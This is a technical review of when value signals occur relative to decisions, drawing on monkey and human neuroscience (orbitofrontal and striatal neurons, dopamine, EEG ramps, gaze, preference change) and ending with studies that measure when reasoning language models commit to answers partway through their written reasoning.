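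The brain may also use offer values for purposes other than choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that orbitofrontal neurons compute the value of a good whenever it matters for behaviour, even if the animal has no choice to make, and that values can guide processes such as attention, emotion and learning. If so, offer value cells would be active during a choice task whether or not the choice depended on them. Ballesta and colleagues accordingly describe the idea that values are compared in this region as a hypothesis that the recordings had suggested but not confirmed.

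To look for a closer connection, Shi and colleagues offered two monkeys a choice of juices over 241 sessions, presenting the offers either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less consistently, and the firing of offer value cells varied over a narrower range. This fits the proposed circuit, because weaker inputs should make a comparison less reliable. But the evidence for the narrower range is modest (p = 0.06 on one test, 0.02 on another), and the extra demand on memory could have affected the cells and the choices separately.

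Sequential offers also biased the monkeys towards the juice they generally preferred. This bias did not appear in the activity that Shi and colleagues associate with valuing or comparing the offers. It emerged only late in the trial, shortly before the eye movement. A choice can apparently still change after the orbitofrontal comparison, so a chosen-value signal at that stage may occur before the monkey commits to an option.

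Results from monkeys may not carry over to rodents. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes corresponding groups of cells in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, but these cells are tied to spatial position. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that in rats, different cells encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, and there is no sign of a combined value.

### When the ventral striatum comes to favour the chosen offer

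Presenting the offers one at a time shows when a value signal begins to depend on the choice. Strait, Sleezer and Hayden (2015), in *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, used this design to record 124 cells in the ventral striatum, a deep structure that receives input from the orbitofrontal cortex and its neighbours. They compared these cells with 156 from one of those neighbours, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

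Two monkeys chose between gambles for water. Each gamble appeared as a bar whose colour showed the size of the prize and whose coloured portion showed the chance of winning it. The first gamble appeared for 400 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 600, and the second followed the same schedule. The monkey then fixed its eyes on a central point for 100 milliseconds, after which both gambles reappeared and it could choose one by looking at it. The second gamble therefore appeared at least 1.1 seconds before the monkey could respond.

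At first, the cells did not distinguish the gamble the monkey would take from the one it would reject. After the first gamble appeared, 12.9% of cells encoded the chosen value and the same share encoded the unchosen value. In the half second after the second gamble appeared, the shares were 9.7% and 12.9%. More cells encoded the chosen value than the unchosen value only in the last half second of the second gamble's period, when the shares were 15.3% and 6.5%. The 6.5% share is close to the 5% expected by chance.

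Comparing two values requires both of them, so the late pattern looks more like the result of a comparison than the comparison itself. A better candidate for the comparison came earlier, soon after the second gamble appeared. Cells that fired more for a valuable second gamble tended to fire less if the first had been valuable, and vice versa. Across the population, the coefficients for the two gambles correlated at −0.29. Strait and colleagues interpret this opposition as a sign of mutual inhibition, in which the representations of two options suppress each other until one prevails. The value of that option would then remain while the other's faded, which is what the cells showed half a second later.

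The shift from both values to one was gradual, but this does not show that individual decisions were gradual. If the monkey decided abruptly, but at a different moment on each trial, averaging over trials would also produce a gradual shift.

The preference for the chosen value was first detectable in the ventral striatum in a window that began 420 milliseconds after the second gamble appeared, and in the prefrontal cells about a second later. When a signal becomes statistically detectable depends on its strength as well as its timing, so this order does not establish that the choice is made in the striatum and then passed to the cortex. A more sensitive analysis did find choice-related activity in the prefrontal cells before the eye movement. Strait and colleagues add that either or both regions may receive copies of signals from elsewhere.

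An early signal can predict the choice without being a decision. A decoder could predict the monkey's choice better than chance from striatal activity 240 milliseconds after the first gamble appeared, although Strait and colleagues warn that this brief peak may be noise. The monkey had not yet seen the second gamble, so it could not have compared the two. But a good first gamble is more likely to be chosen. In the worked example with uniform values, an observer who knew only the value of A could predict the choice correctly 75% of the time.

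The task may also affect whether a region seems to compare values. In an earlier experiment, Cai, Kim and Lee found that 20% of ventral striatum cells encoded the sum of two values, but they found no significant encoding of the difference or of the chosen value. Strait and colleagues suspect that their own results differed because they presented the options in sequence. Results from the orbitofrontal cortex are also mixed. In the juice experiments, value difference explained its activity poorly. But in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two stimuli in sequence and found that many cells encoded the difference once the second appeared.

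### Dopamine and the option about to be taken

Dopamine neurons are midbrain cells whose firing appears to signal prediction errors. When a new offer appears, the error is the value the animal now expects minus the value it expected before, so a larger burst indicates a better prospect. With two offers on the screen, however, "the value the animal now expects" could mean several things.

*Choice values*, a commentary by Niv, Daw and Dayan (2006), describes an experiment in which Morris, Nevet and colleagues (2006) tested monkeys on two kinds of trial. Each of four images led to juice or water with a fixed probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. On most trials the monkey saw one image and responded to it, so the researchers could measure how strongly the neurons reacted to each image alone. On occasional decision trials the monkey saw two images, waited a couple of seconds and chose one.

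The monkeys often chose the less valuable image. They divided their choices roughly in proportion to the images' values, a common habit that yields less reward than always choosing the better one. This helped the researchers, because a signal for the better option's value differs from a signal for the chosen option's value only when the monkey chooses the worse option. Suppose the images are rewarded with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the monkey chooses the better one on three quarters of trials. The two signals would then differ only on the remaining quarter, when the better option's value is 0.75 and the chosen option's value is 0.25.

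| What the burst might signal | Monkey takes the 0.75 image | Monkey takes the 0.25 image |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, weighted by how often it takes each | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Value of the better image | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Value of the chosen image | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each row corresponds to a learning algorithm. The critic in an actor-critic system estimates the weighted average, Q-learning uses the value of the better image, and SARSA (state-action-reward-state-action) uses the value of the action the learner actually takes.

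The recordings matched the last row. The average response to a pair of images was nearly the same as the response to the chosen image alone, and it reflected the choice within 200 milliseconds, which was seconds before the monkey could act. Niv and colleagues conclude that the firing reflects a choice already made, which counts against theories that this burst selects the action. Morris and colleagues also argue that the decision comes from elsewhere, because dopamine neurons have no spatial or motor properties, so the size of the burst would not indicate which way to move.

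In rats, however, Roesch and colleagues (2007) found that dopamine neurons signalled the better option whichever one the rat took (middle row of the table). Because the signal stayed the same when the choice changed, it cannot be a readout of that choice, and it cannot explain why the rat took one option on some trials and the other on the rest.

Both findings could be correct if the rats' neurons responded before the animals decided and the monkeys' neurons responded afterwards. Niv and colleagues note that the monkeys had trained on the same images for weeks, which might have let them decide unusually fast. The species and tasks also differ, so the disagreement does not show that either group misread its data.

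The test assumes that each image has a stable value. If values fluctuate from trial to trial, as in the Thurstonian model, a monkey might take the 0.25 image because it briefly rated that image higher. The chosen option would then always be the better one at that moment, and the last two rows of the table would coincide. But the 0.25 image would win mainly when its rating was unusually high. If both ratings have the same bell-curve noise, large enough for the 0.25 image to win a quarter of the time, its rating averages about 0.72 on the trials it wins. So if the neurons receive the fluctuating ratings, a burst that matched the usual response to the 0.25 image would count against this explanation.

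Niv and colleagues also point out that responses on decision trials resembled those on single-image trials only on average and were much more variable. The average may hide differences between trials, such as those on which the monkey changed its mind while waiting. They add that the monkeys had stopped learning, so the error signal had no apparent function during the experiment. In an animal still learning, the same signal could affect later choices, as a critic's output does. Morris and colleagues propose that dopamine does this by changing the strength of connections between neurons.

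### Learned values and drifting neurons

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn that slow drift in a neuron's firing can be mistaken for a value signal. This is less of a concern in experiments where juice amounts or gambles change unpredictably from one trial to the next. Firing that drifts over several minutes will correlate with those offers only by chance, and the usual statistical tests account for such chance correlations.

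Learned values are more vulnerable to false correlations because each reward changes them only a little. Suppose a learned value and a neuron's firing are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.95 between one trial and the next. The variance of their measured correlation is then about (1 + 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 19.5 times what it would be if the trials were independent. A session of 400 trials provides about as much evidence as 20 independent trials. A test that treats all 400 as independent would find a significant correlation well over half the time.

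Real neurons carry activity over from trial to trial. Strait and colleagues found that the outcome of the previous gamble still affected 28.2% of cells in the ventral striatum when the next gamble appeared. This carryover did not look like a signal of the new gamble's value, because that value was random. In a learning task it could, because learned values depend on recent outcomes, so a neuron that still reflects the last reward will correlate with the learned value.

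One remedy is to test each neuron against learned values from other sessions. The neuron cannot have encoded values from a session in which it was not recorded, so these correlations show how strong a correlation can arise from drift alone. The neuron counts as an action-value neuron only if its correlation with values from its own session exceeds nearly all of the others. This makes the test less sensitive, since it may miss a neuron that does encode a slowly changing value.

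*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* replies to the criticism by applying tests based on shuffled and artificial data to recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. It concludes that slow drift cannot fully account for the action-value signals there. This answers the objection about drift better than the objection about choice probabilities, because most of those neurons carried mixed signals.

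### What recordings can exclude

A recording can rule out a causal account if it shows a signal that the account says should be absent or should appear at a different time. Strait and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that the choice cannot be complete before information reaches the ventral striatum, because cells there encode the values of both gambles before they encode the chosen one more strongly.

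It is harder to show that a signal contributes to the choice. One approach uses random variation in firing. If offer value cells drive choices, a monkey given identical offers on many trials should be slightly more likely to take a juice when the cells for that juice happen to signal a higher value. Choice probability measures this relationship. *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2015) reports that it is small for offer value cells.

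Strait and colleagues made a similar calculation. They removed the part of each cell's firing that the first gamble's value, probability and prize could explain, then tested whether the remainder predicted the choice. It did in 8.9% of cells, before the second gamble had appeared. The remainder therefore could not reflect a choice already made by comparing the gambles, but a common cause remains possible, such as a leaning towards the first gamble that also altered the cells' firing. The effect was small. The average absolute correlation was 0.046, and about 0.035 would be expected by chance with 510 trials, the average number per cell.

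A neuron can help determine a choice even if its firing is only weakly related to that choice. Suppose the average firing of 10,000 neurons determines a choice. If their fluctuations are independent, each neuron has a correlation of only 0.01 with the average. If every pair of neurons shares a correlation of 0.01, each neuron's correlation with the average rises to 0.10. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa make the general point that choice probability depends on these shared fluctuations as well as on a neuron's own contribution.

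The same arithmetic applies to a neuron outside the group that has no influence on the choice. If its fluctuations have the same correlation of 0.01 with those of each neuron in the group, its correlation with the group's average is also about 0.10. Its choice probability would be nearly the same as that of a neuron that helps make the decision.

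## Timing in human studies: before, during and after the decision

With scalp electrodes and eye trackers, researchers can follow a decision millisecond by millisecond, from when two snacks appear on a screen to when the person presses a key to choose one. But people, like language models, can settle on an option before they respond, so a value signal that comes before the key press may still come after the commitment point.

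Models of human choice usually divide the response time into three parts:

response time = sensory delay + decision time + motor delay.

Suppose a person presses the key 1,000 milliseconds after the snacks appear. If seeing the snacks takes 300 milliseconds, and preparing and making the press takes 400, the person committed to a snack at 600 milliseconds. A value signal that appears 200 milliseconds before the press therefore comes 200 milliseconds after commitment. Researchers cannot observe the moment of commitment directly, so they estimate the delays from behaviour or look for brain activity whose time course fits a decision in progress.

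### Aligning brain activity to the stimulus or the response

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp that large populations of neurons produce together. A single trial is very noisy, so researchers align many trials to a chosen moment and average them. In a stimulus-locked average, time zero is when the options appear. Activity that follows the options at a fixed delay survives the averaging, while activity that accompanies the key press blurs because it falls at a different time on each trial. In a response-locked average, time zero is the key press, so activity tied to the press survives and activity tied to the options blurs.

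In *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024) used both alignments to separate people's reactions to how appealing a pair of options is from the process of choosing between the two. Their 39 participants rated consumer goods from 0 to 10, then chose between pairs while 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity. They had up to four seconds for each choice and typically took about 1.7 seconds. Afterwards they went through the pairs again and rated how much they liked each pair, how anxious the choice had made them and how confident they were in it.

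Many of these measures overlap, so the researchers combined eight of them into two scores per trial. The appraisal score was high when the two items were valuable on average and the person liked the pair. The difficulty score was high when the items were close in value and the person lacked confidence. The average value of the items and the size of the difference between them don't depend on which one the person chooses, so the argument relies on timing.

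The two scores were associated with brain activity at different times and scalp locations. Appraisal affected the stimulus-locked average over the parietal scalp, towards the back of the head, most strongly about 710 milliseconds after the items appeared. It had no detectable effect on the response-locked average. Difficulty affected only the response-locked average, with one effect towards the front of the head that peaked 566 milliseconds before the key press and another towards the back that peaked 818 milliseconds before it. The statistical evidence for the appraisal effect was weaker (p = 0.04).

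Frömer and colleagues interpret the early signal as an automatic emotional reaction to the items, or as extra attention to appealing ones. If so, the signal reflects value and arises before the choice, but does not drive it. The timing is consistent with this interpretation but doesn't prove it, because a brain that used an early appraisal to choose could also produce a signal time-locked to the items' appearance. The separate locations on the scalp suggest two processes, but one could still influence the other.

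### How a fixed response turns into a ramp

The difficulty signal looked like a better candidate for the decision itself. In a popular family of models, the brain adds up noisy evidence for each option until the total reaches a threshold, and then commits. Earlier studies had identified the centroparietal positivity (CPP), a positive voltage over the upper back of the head, as a possible trace of this accumulation. When trials are aligned to the key press and averaged, the CPP climbs to a peak around the press. On slow trials it starts climbing earlier relative to the press and climbs more gradually than on fast trials, so it is higher a few hundred milliseconds before the press.

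Frömer and colleagues instead found that the activity peaked more than half a second before the key press. Between 700 and 200 milliseconds before the key press, the CPP was larger on fast trials than on slow ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. A second experiment with another 39 people gave the same result. However, when the researchers kept only the trials with response times below 1.25 seconds, the expected pattern returned.

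They suspected that averaging had created it. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on every trial the brain produces the same flat pulse of 10 microvolts, which begins 400 milliseconds after the items appear and ends at 800. It produces nothing else, and no accumulation takes place. Three groups of trials have these response times:

- fast: 500, 550 and 600 milliseconds
- medium: 600, 700 and 800 milliseconds
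- slow: 900, 1,000 and 1,100 milliseconds

The pulse starts 300 milliseconds before the key press on a trial with a response time of 700 milliseconds, and 400 milliseconds before it when the response time is 800 milliseconds. The table gives the response-locked averages in microvolts.

| Milliseconds before the key press | 700–600 | 600–500 | 500–400 | 400–300 | 300–200 | 200–100 | 100–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
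| Fast trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Medium trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow trials | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 |

No trial contains a ramp, but the averages in the fast and medium rows still resemble accumulation to a threshold. Both climb to 10 microvolts before the key press, and the medium one starts earlier and takes twice as long to get there. They climb only because the time from the start of the pulse to the key press varies across trials. The artefact is visible in the slow trials, where the pulse ends before the person responds and the peak falls earlier relative to the key press. Frömer and colleagues saw the same shift in their own recordings, where response times were long. In the earlier studies, people responded in roughly 750 to 1,000 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for activity evoked by the stimulus to overlap with the response.

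### Separating the two components

If response times vary, a regression can estimate the two kinds of activity together. The model is

voltage at time *t* = *S*(*t* − time of stimulus) + *R*(*t* − time of response) + noise,

where *S* is a waveform that follows every stimulus and *R* is a waveform that surrounds every response. Fitting both at once, a method known as deconvolution, assigns each part of the signal to the event that it follows more faithfully. In the example above, the fit would put the whole pulse into *S* and leave *R* flat. The method needs the variation in response times. If everyone always responded after exactly 700 milliseconds, nothing could tell the two waveforms apart.

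Deconvolution did not change the main results of Frömer and colleagues' own experiment, which still showed an appraisal signal after the stimulus and difficulty signals before the response. They then applied deconvolution to four earlier data sets. In one, 21 people chose between snacks within 1.25 seconds. The other three involved perceptual decisions: finding the odd object in a circle of objects (40 people), judging which of two overlaid gratings had the higher contrast (17), and judging whether a set of coloured circles was more blue or more red (17).

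The usual analysis showed the ramp in all four data sets, with a more gradual climb on slower or harder trials. After deconvolution, none showed significant response-locked evidence of accumulation. However, deconvolution could have moved a real accumulation signal into the stimulus waveform. Frömer and colleagues simulated that case and found that the signal should then appear as a larger stimulus-locked response on fast trials. The odd-object data contained this pattern, and the contrast data were ambiguous.

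They do not claim that the CPP never reflects accumulation. One earlier experiment is hard to explain by overlap alone. People watched for a stimulus to fade, and when the experimenters briefly made the stimulus stronger again, the CPP dipped and then started rising again.

### When the correction removes a real ramp

O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*, object that deconvolution would remove a real accumulation signal too. The method assumes that all activity has a fixed timing relative to either the stimulus or the response. Accumulation doesn't fit this assumption because it begins just after the stimulus and ends at the response, so its duration varies with response time.

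A true ramp might rise from 0 to 10 over 500 milliseconds on a fast trial and over 1,000 milliseconds on a slow one. At 250 milliseconds after the stimulus, it would be at 5 on the fast trial and 2.5 on the slow one. At 250 milliseconds before the response, it would be at 5 and 7.5. No fixed waveform matches the ramp in either alignment, so the regression assigns its early part to the stimulus-locked *S* and its late part to the response-locked *R*. Removing *S* then lowers the signal close to the response on fast trials and further before it on slow trials, which shrinks the difference that had revealed the ramp.

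O'Connell and colleagues simulated this with settings matched to the analysis of the contrast data. Deconvolution greatly reduced a difference between fast and slow trials that they had built into the signal. It also produced a spurious difference before the stimulus appeared, like the one that had made the real contrast data ambiguous. Both accounts therefore predict a null result after deconvolution, so such a result cannot decide between them. The simulations don't show that the earlier data sets contain real accumulation either. For that claim, O'Connell and colleagues rely on other evidence, such as the finding that random fluctuations in a stimulus while a person is deciding alter the build-up of the CPP and predict what the person then does.

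Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* reports that, after the same kind of deconvolution, the CPP still varied with the estimated speed of accumulation, but an effect found 400 to 200 milliseconds before the response was gone. In *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates in distinct neural decision signals*, people received evidence in separate samples, and the centroparietal signal was mostly a brief response to each sample rather than a buildup over the whole trial. *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels* finds that the signal rose more steeply after a stronger pulse of evidence, and interprets this as accumulation within each pulse.

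This dispute is almost entirely about perception. For choices based on value, O'Connell and colleagues accept that Frömer and colleagues have compelling evidence that the CPP does not trace the process leading to the choice. They suggest that it may reflect recognition of the items, which must happen before their values can be compared. That would explain why it peaks so long before the key press.

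The difficulty signals also remain unexplained. Frömer and colleagues suggest that they reflect monitoring, such as a sense of conflict or confidence that helps a person decide whether to keep looking at the options. If so, a signal that tracks the difference between two values half a second before the response need not be part of the comparison.

### Gaze that turns to the chosen option

Eye movements show the same problem more clearly. As people get closer to pressing a key to choose between two snacks on a screen, they look more and more at the one they will choose, and they usually choose the one they looked at last. The standard explanation is that looking at an option makes it seem more valuable and so helps to cause the choice. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) test the alternative that people commit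 first and then look at what they have chosen.

The standard explanation has a precise form, the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich and other colleagues introduced in 2010. Evidence accumulates towards one threshold for the left item and another for the right. While the person looks at the left item, it drifts towards the left threshold at an average rate proportional to

*v*(left) − θ · *v*(right),

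where *v* is an item's value and θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the item that the person isn't looking at. While the person looks at the right item, the discount applies to the left one. The original fit put θ at 0.3, which means that an item loses 70% of its value whenever the eyes are elsewhere.

Suppose the left snack is worth 7 and the right one 4. The drift is 7 − 1.2 = 5.8 while the person looks left and 2.1 − 4 = −1.9 while the person looks right, a difference of 7.7. For snacks worth 4 and 1, the values are still 3 apart, but the drift is 3.7 while the person looks left and 0.2 while the person looks right, a difference of only 3.5. The difference in drift is always 0.7 times the sum of the two values, so when both snacks are good, gaze should affect the choice more and the last look should predict it better.

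The model also predicts that the extra time spent looking at the chosen item will be longer when a choice contradicts the person's own ratings than when it agrees with them. Someone who chooses the lower-rated snack has probably looked at it for most of the time, because otherwise they would have chosen the higher-rated one.

Zylberberg and colleagues tested both predictions on published data and found support for neither. In four data sets, the link between the last look and the choice either did not vary with the total value of the snacks or was weaker when the total was high. In seven data sets from six studies, the extra looking time did not differ significantly between consistent and inconsistent choices. Two more recent models, in which people direct their gaze to gather information efficiently, failed in the same ways.

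They then built a model in which evidence accumulates to a threshold regardless of where the person is looking, so gaze has no influence on the choice. After the threshold is reached, the eyes take about 350 milliseconds to move to the chosen item, and the key press usually takes longer. They fitted this model only to choices and response times, yet it reproduced the gradual turn of gaze towards the chosen item. Here too the gradual slope comes from averaging across trials, because on each trial the eyes jump once, at a moment that varies relative to the key press.

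If gaze follows the choice, people should still be turning towards the chosen item after the key press, because on some trials their eyes will not have reached it by then. Most participants looked at the chosen item more in the 200 milliseconds after the press than in the 200 milliseconds before it. However, the rejected snack usually vanished as soon as the person responded, and people may have anticipated that. Results from a different task also suggest that gaze follows the choice. When people are asked to pick the snack to reject, they look more at the one they like less.

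The new model, in which gaze only follows commitment, does not explain what happens early in a trial. When a person looked at the items only two or three times before responding, a longer first look made the first item more likely to be chosen. Experiments that control how long people look at each option also show that looking affects choice, but they typically move choice probabilities only 2 to 4 percentage points from 50%. Some of the large correlation between gaze and choice may therefore come from attention that influences the decision, and much of the rest from gaze after the decision. A hybrid of the two models did not fit all the data either.

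A reviewer of Zylberberg and colleagues' paper objected that the delays in the model are implausibly long. In monkeys that report a perceptual decision by moving their eyes, about 100 milliseconds pass between reaching the decision threshold and the movement, so a delay of 350 milliseconds may include part of the decision. Zylberberg and colleagues concede that the estimate is long. When they varied the delay, the predicted effects changed in size but not in pattern.

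These results also matter for interpreting brain recordings. If people look at the chosen item for the last few hundred milliseconds before the key press, any neural activity that reflects the value of what they are looking at will resemble a chosen-value signal during that time, without having contributed to the choice.

### Values that change with choosing

So far, each item's value has stayed fixed while the choice and the signals moved around it. But people often report liking an item more after they have chosen it and less after they have rejected it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s with the free-choice experiment, in which people rate a set of items, choose between pairs that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The usual measure is the spreading of alternatives:

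spreading = (second rating − first rating of the chosen item) − (second rating − first rating of the rejected item).

The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance. A hard choice leaves people uneasy, and they relieve the unease by persuading themselves that the chosen item was better all along. If so, the choice causes the rise in value.

In 2010 Chen and Risen showed that spreading can appear when no value has changed. For example, item A may be worth 6 to someone and item B worth 4, but noise leads the person to rate both at 5. The person then chooses A four times out of five, because A is worth more to them. The second ratings have new noise and average 6 for A and 4 for B. When the person chose A, the spreading is (6 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 2. When the person chose B, it is −2. The average spreading is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The choice provides information about values that the first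 ratings missed, so sorting the items by choice makes the correction of the first ratings look like a change in value.

As a control, Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing. A choice can't influence ratings already given, so any spreading in this group comes from the artefact. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, ran both versions with 108 sweet snacks. Spreading was 5.0 points in the 65 people who chose between the two ratings and 2.6 points in the 58 who chose last. The artefact therefore accounts for about half of the apparent change but not the rest. Other laboratories have also found more spreading when people choose between the ratings.

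### Revaluation during deliberation

The remaining change might still come before the commitment point. Someone torn between two equally rated snacks may notice that one is crunchy, or remember being disappointed by the other. If the values move apart as the person thinks, and the person commits once the gap is large enough, the revised values help cause the choice. The second rating would then reflect the revised values. Lee and Daunizeau describe this as choosing what one has come to like. *Choice-induced preference change may be the result of fluctuating attention to attributes* proposes a related mechanism, in which attention moves between an item's attributes during deliberation and so changes the later rating.

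To compare the two explanations, Lee and Daunizeau also asked people how certain they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. If people revise values in order to reach a decision, they should do so more when they are unsure of the initial values, and a successful revision should leave them more confident. Dissonance theory, on their reading, predicts the most change after unconfident choices, because those should cause the most discomfort. The results matched revision during deliberation, since spreading was larger when people had been less certain of the values and when they were more confident in the choice.

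This evidence is indirect. Lee and Daunizeau acknowledge that nobody had previously derived these predictions from dissonance theory, so a defender of the theory could reject them. The artefact may also contribute to the pattern. The effect of confidence was only just significantly stronger than in the group that rated twice before choosing (p = 0.049), and the effect of certainty was not significantly stronger (p = 0.096).

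In some brain imaging studies, activity during the choice predicts how much people's ratings will change. Other studies suggest that processes after the choice contribute to the change. Stimulating parts of the frontal cortex after people choose reduces the change, although the stimulation might disrupt values they had already revised. One study found a change only for choices that people could later remember, which is hard to explain if the values changed earlier. But patients with amnesia show the usual change even though they remember their choices poorly.

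The clearest way to isolate an effect of choosing is to remove the deliberation. Sharot and colleagues had people choose between items they could not see, so their preferences could not guide the choice. Their ratings still spread by 0.07. In other experiments by the same group, the spread was 0.38 after ordinary choices and 0.11 in the control that measures the statistical artefact, where people rated the items twice before choosing. Lee and Daunizeau stress that 0.07 is smaller than the artefact alone, but the fairer comparison is with 0.38 − 0.11 = 0.27, because blind choices don't reflect preferences and so don't produce the artefact. A process after the choice could therefore account for about a quarter of the real change. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate experiments and have wide margins of error.

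### Value ratings collected after a choice

Researchers who look for value signals often need a rating for each option, and when they collect it can affect what they find. In Lee and Daunizeau's experiment, people's ratings predicted 68.5% of their choices when given before choosing and 78.7% when given afterwards. In the group that rated twice before choosing, the second ratings also predicted choices better than the first, and the gain was only about 3.6 percentage points smaller. Most of the improvement therefore appears even when the choice cannot have influenced the ratings.

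If choosing an item raises its rating, ratings collected afterwards partly reflect the choice, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to test whether a brain signal drives choices. A signal that represents only which item the person took will correlate with these ratings, even among items that the person valued equally beforehand. After all the choices, Frömer and colleagues asked people to rate how much they liked each pair, and those ratings best predicted the early appraisal signal. They found similar signals when they separately analysed the values from the initial ratings, so an effect of choosing on liking is unlikely to explain the result.

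Ratings collected before the choice have the opposite weakness, because they miss any revision during deliberation. A choice that contradicts them may still match the values the person held when they committed to it. This could weaken one test of the attentional model, which sorts choices into those consistent and inconsistent with the ratings. Zylberberg and colleagues raise this possibility and tried a version of the model in which the values used in a choice differed randomly from the ratings. It fitted the data no better than their other variant with random variation between trials, which still predicted too much extra looking on inconsistent choices.

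Researchers can estimate how much of the change in ratings comes from noise by collecting ratings before and after the choice and including a group that rates twice before choosing. This design cannot separate revision during deliberation from revision after the choice, because both happen between the two ratings.

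## Timing in language models: readouts taken during written reasoning

A language model can settle on an answer many sentences before writing it, much as a person can settle on a snack several hundred milliseconds before pressing a key. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in text, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens, before answering. A value signal recorded during this reasoning comes before the written answer, but it may come after the model's choice. Researchers can estimate when the model chose by making it answer early.

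### Forcing an answer partway through

The researcher forces an answer by cutting the reasoning off after a sentence, adding a phrase such as "therefore, the final answer is", and recording how the model completes it. This is repeated for every sentence, and the commitment point is the earliest cut after which the forced answer no longer changes.

If the model always picks the most probable next token, letting it continue from the cut would not show when it made its choice. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model reproduces the rest of its original text, including its answer, from any starting point. Its choice would therefore appear settled from the first word.

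In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, give answers at points during its reasoning on four kinds of task. The forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When it had to choose one of several software tools, its answer hardly ever changed. If choices between tasks behave the same way, almost any readout taken during the reasoning would come after the choice.

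A single stray answer can move the commitment point a long way. If 20 cuts all give "story" except the eighteenth, which gives "formula", the commitment point is the nineteenth cut instead of the first. Datta and colleagues found about three such brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical problems, so they also calculated the point with a rule that accepts a new answer only after it has persisted for several sentences.

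Forcing an answer also disturbs the process it measures. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the added phrase pushes the model to settle on an answer it might otherwise have kept weighing. The method shows what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point.

An early readout may also capture a default that the model later abandons. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's state just before its recommendation. In five of the six runs that ended in "drive", the readout was still "walk". The same method gave "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated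 text. Six runs are too few to establish much.

### How early models commit

Scalena and colleagues use a model's confidence to locate the point where it commits to an answer. After each sentence of reasoning, they force the model to answer and record the probability *p* that it gives to its most likely completion. They call the sentence that produces the largest rise in *p* the "commitment boundary". In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary fell 43–68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the task, but only 13–23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's reasoning.

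They then altered numbers in the reasoning on a set of competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and forced an answer there, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95% of runs. Changing half of the numbers after the boundary altered 28% of the answers, so the later text still had some influence.

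Difficulty affects the timing too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could decode the final answers of two large models almost from the start on MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, decoding accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Scalena and colleagues report that the choice of model matters more than the difficulty of the task. Part of the disagreement may arise because they excluded problems that the model could already solve without reasoning, where commitment should occur earliest.

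These studies measure when a model settles on an answer, which may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues computed the log-odds of "yes" against "no" at every token while Qwen3-4B worked through short arithmetic questions. On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer became visible in the text. On one type of question, the model was right only 84% of the time, but its last preference before the answer always matched what it wrote. A probe trained on such a signal would detect the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

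### Choosing a route through a grid

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured commitment and value in gpt-oss-20b. The model had to cross a 9-by-9 map, collecting a key and unlocking a door to reach a goal. At each step it received the whole map as text and was told whether it held the key, but it had no record of its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing, then moved left, right, up or down. A move into a wall left it where it was. The main data set contains 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

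The researchers estimated a value for each state, meaning a position on the map together with whether the model has the key and whether the door is open. They represented a state *s* by φ(*s*), the model's average activations over all its visits to that state, and defined its value as a weighted sum, *g*(*s*) = θ · φ(*s*). If move *a* leads to state *sₐ*, the fitted probability of making that move is

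P(*a*) = exp(*g*(*sₐ*)) / Σ exp(*g*(*s_b*)),

where the sum runs over the four moves. If the moves lead to states worth 2, 1, 0 and 0, for instance, the model should choose them about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. As in the Thurstonian model, the best fit is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to the values that would explain it.

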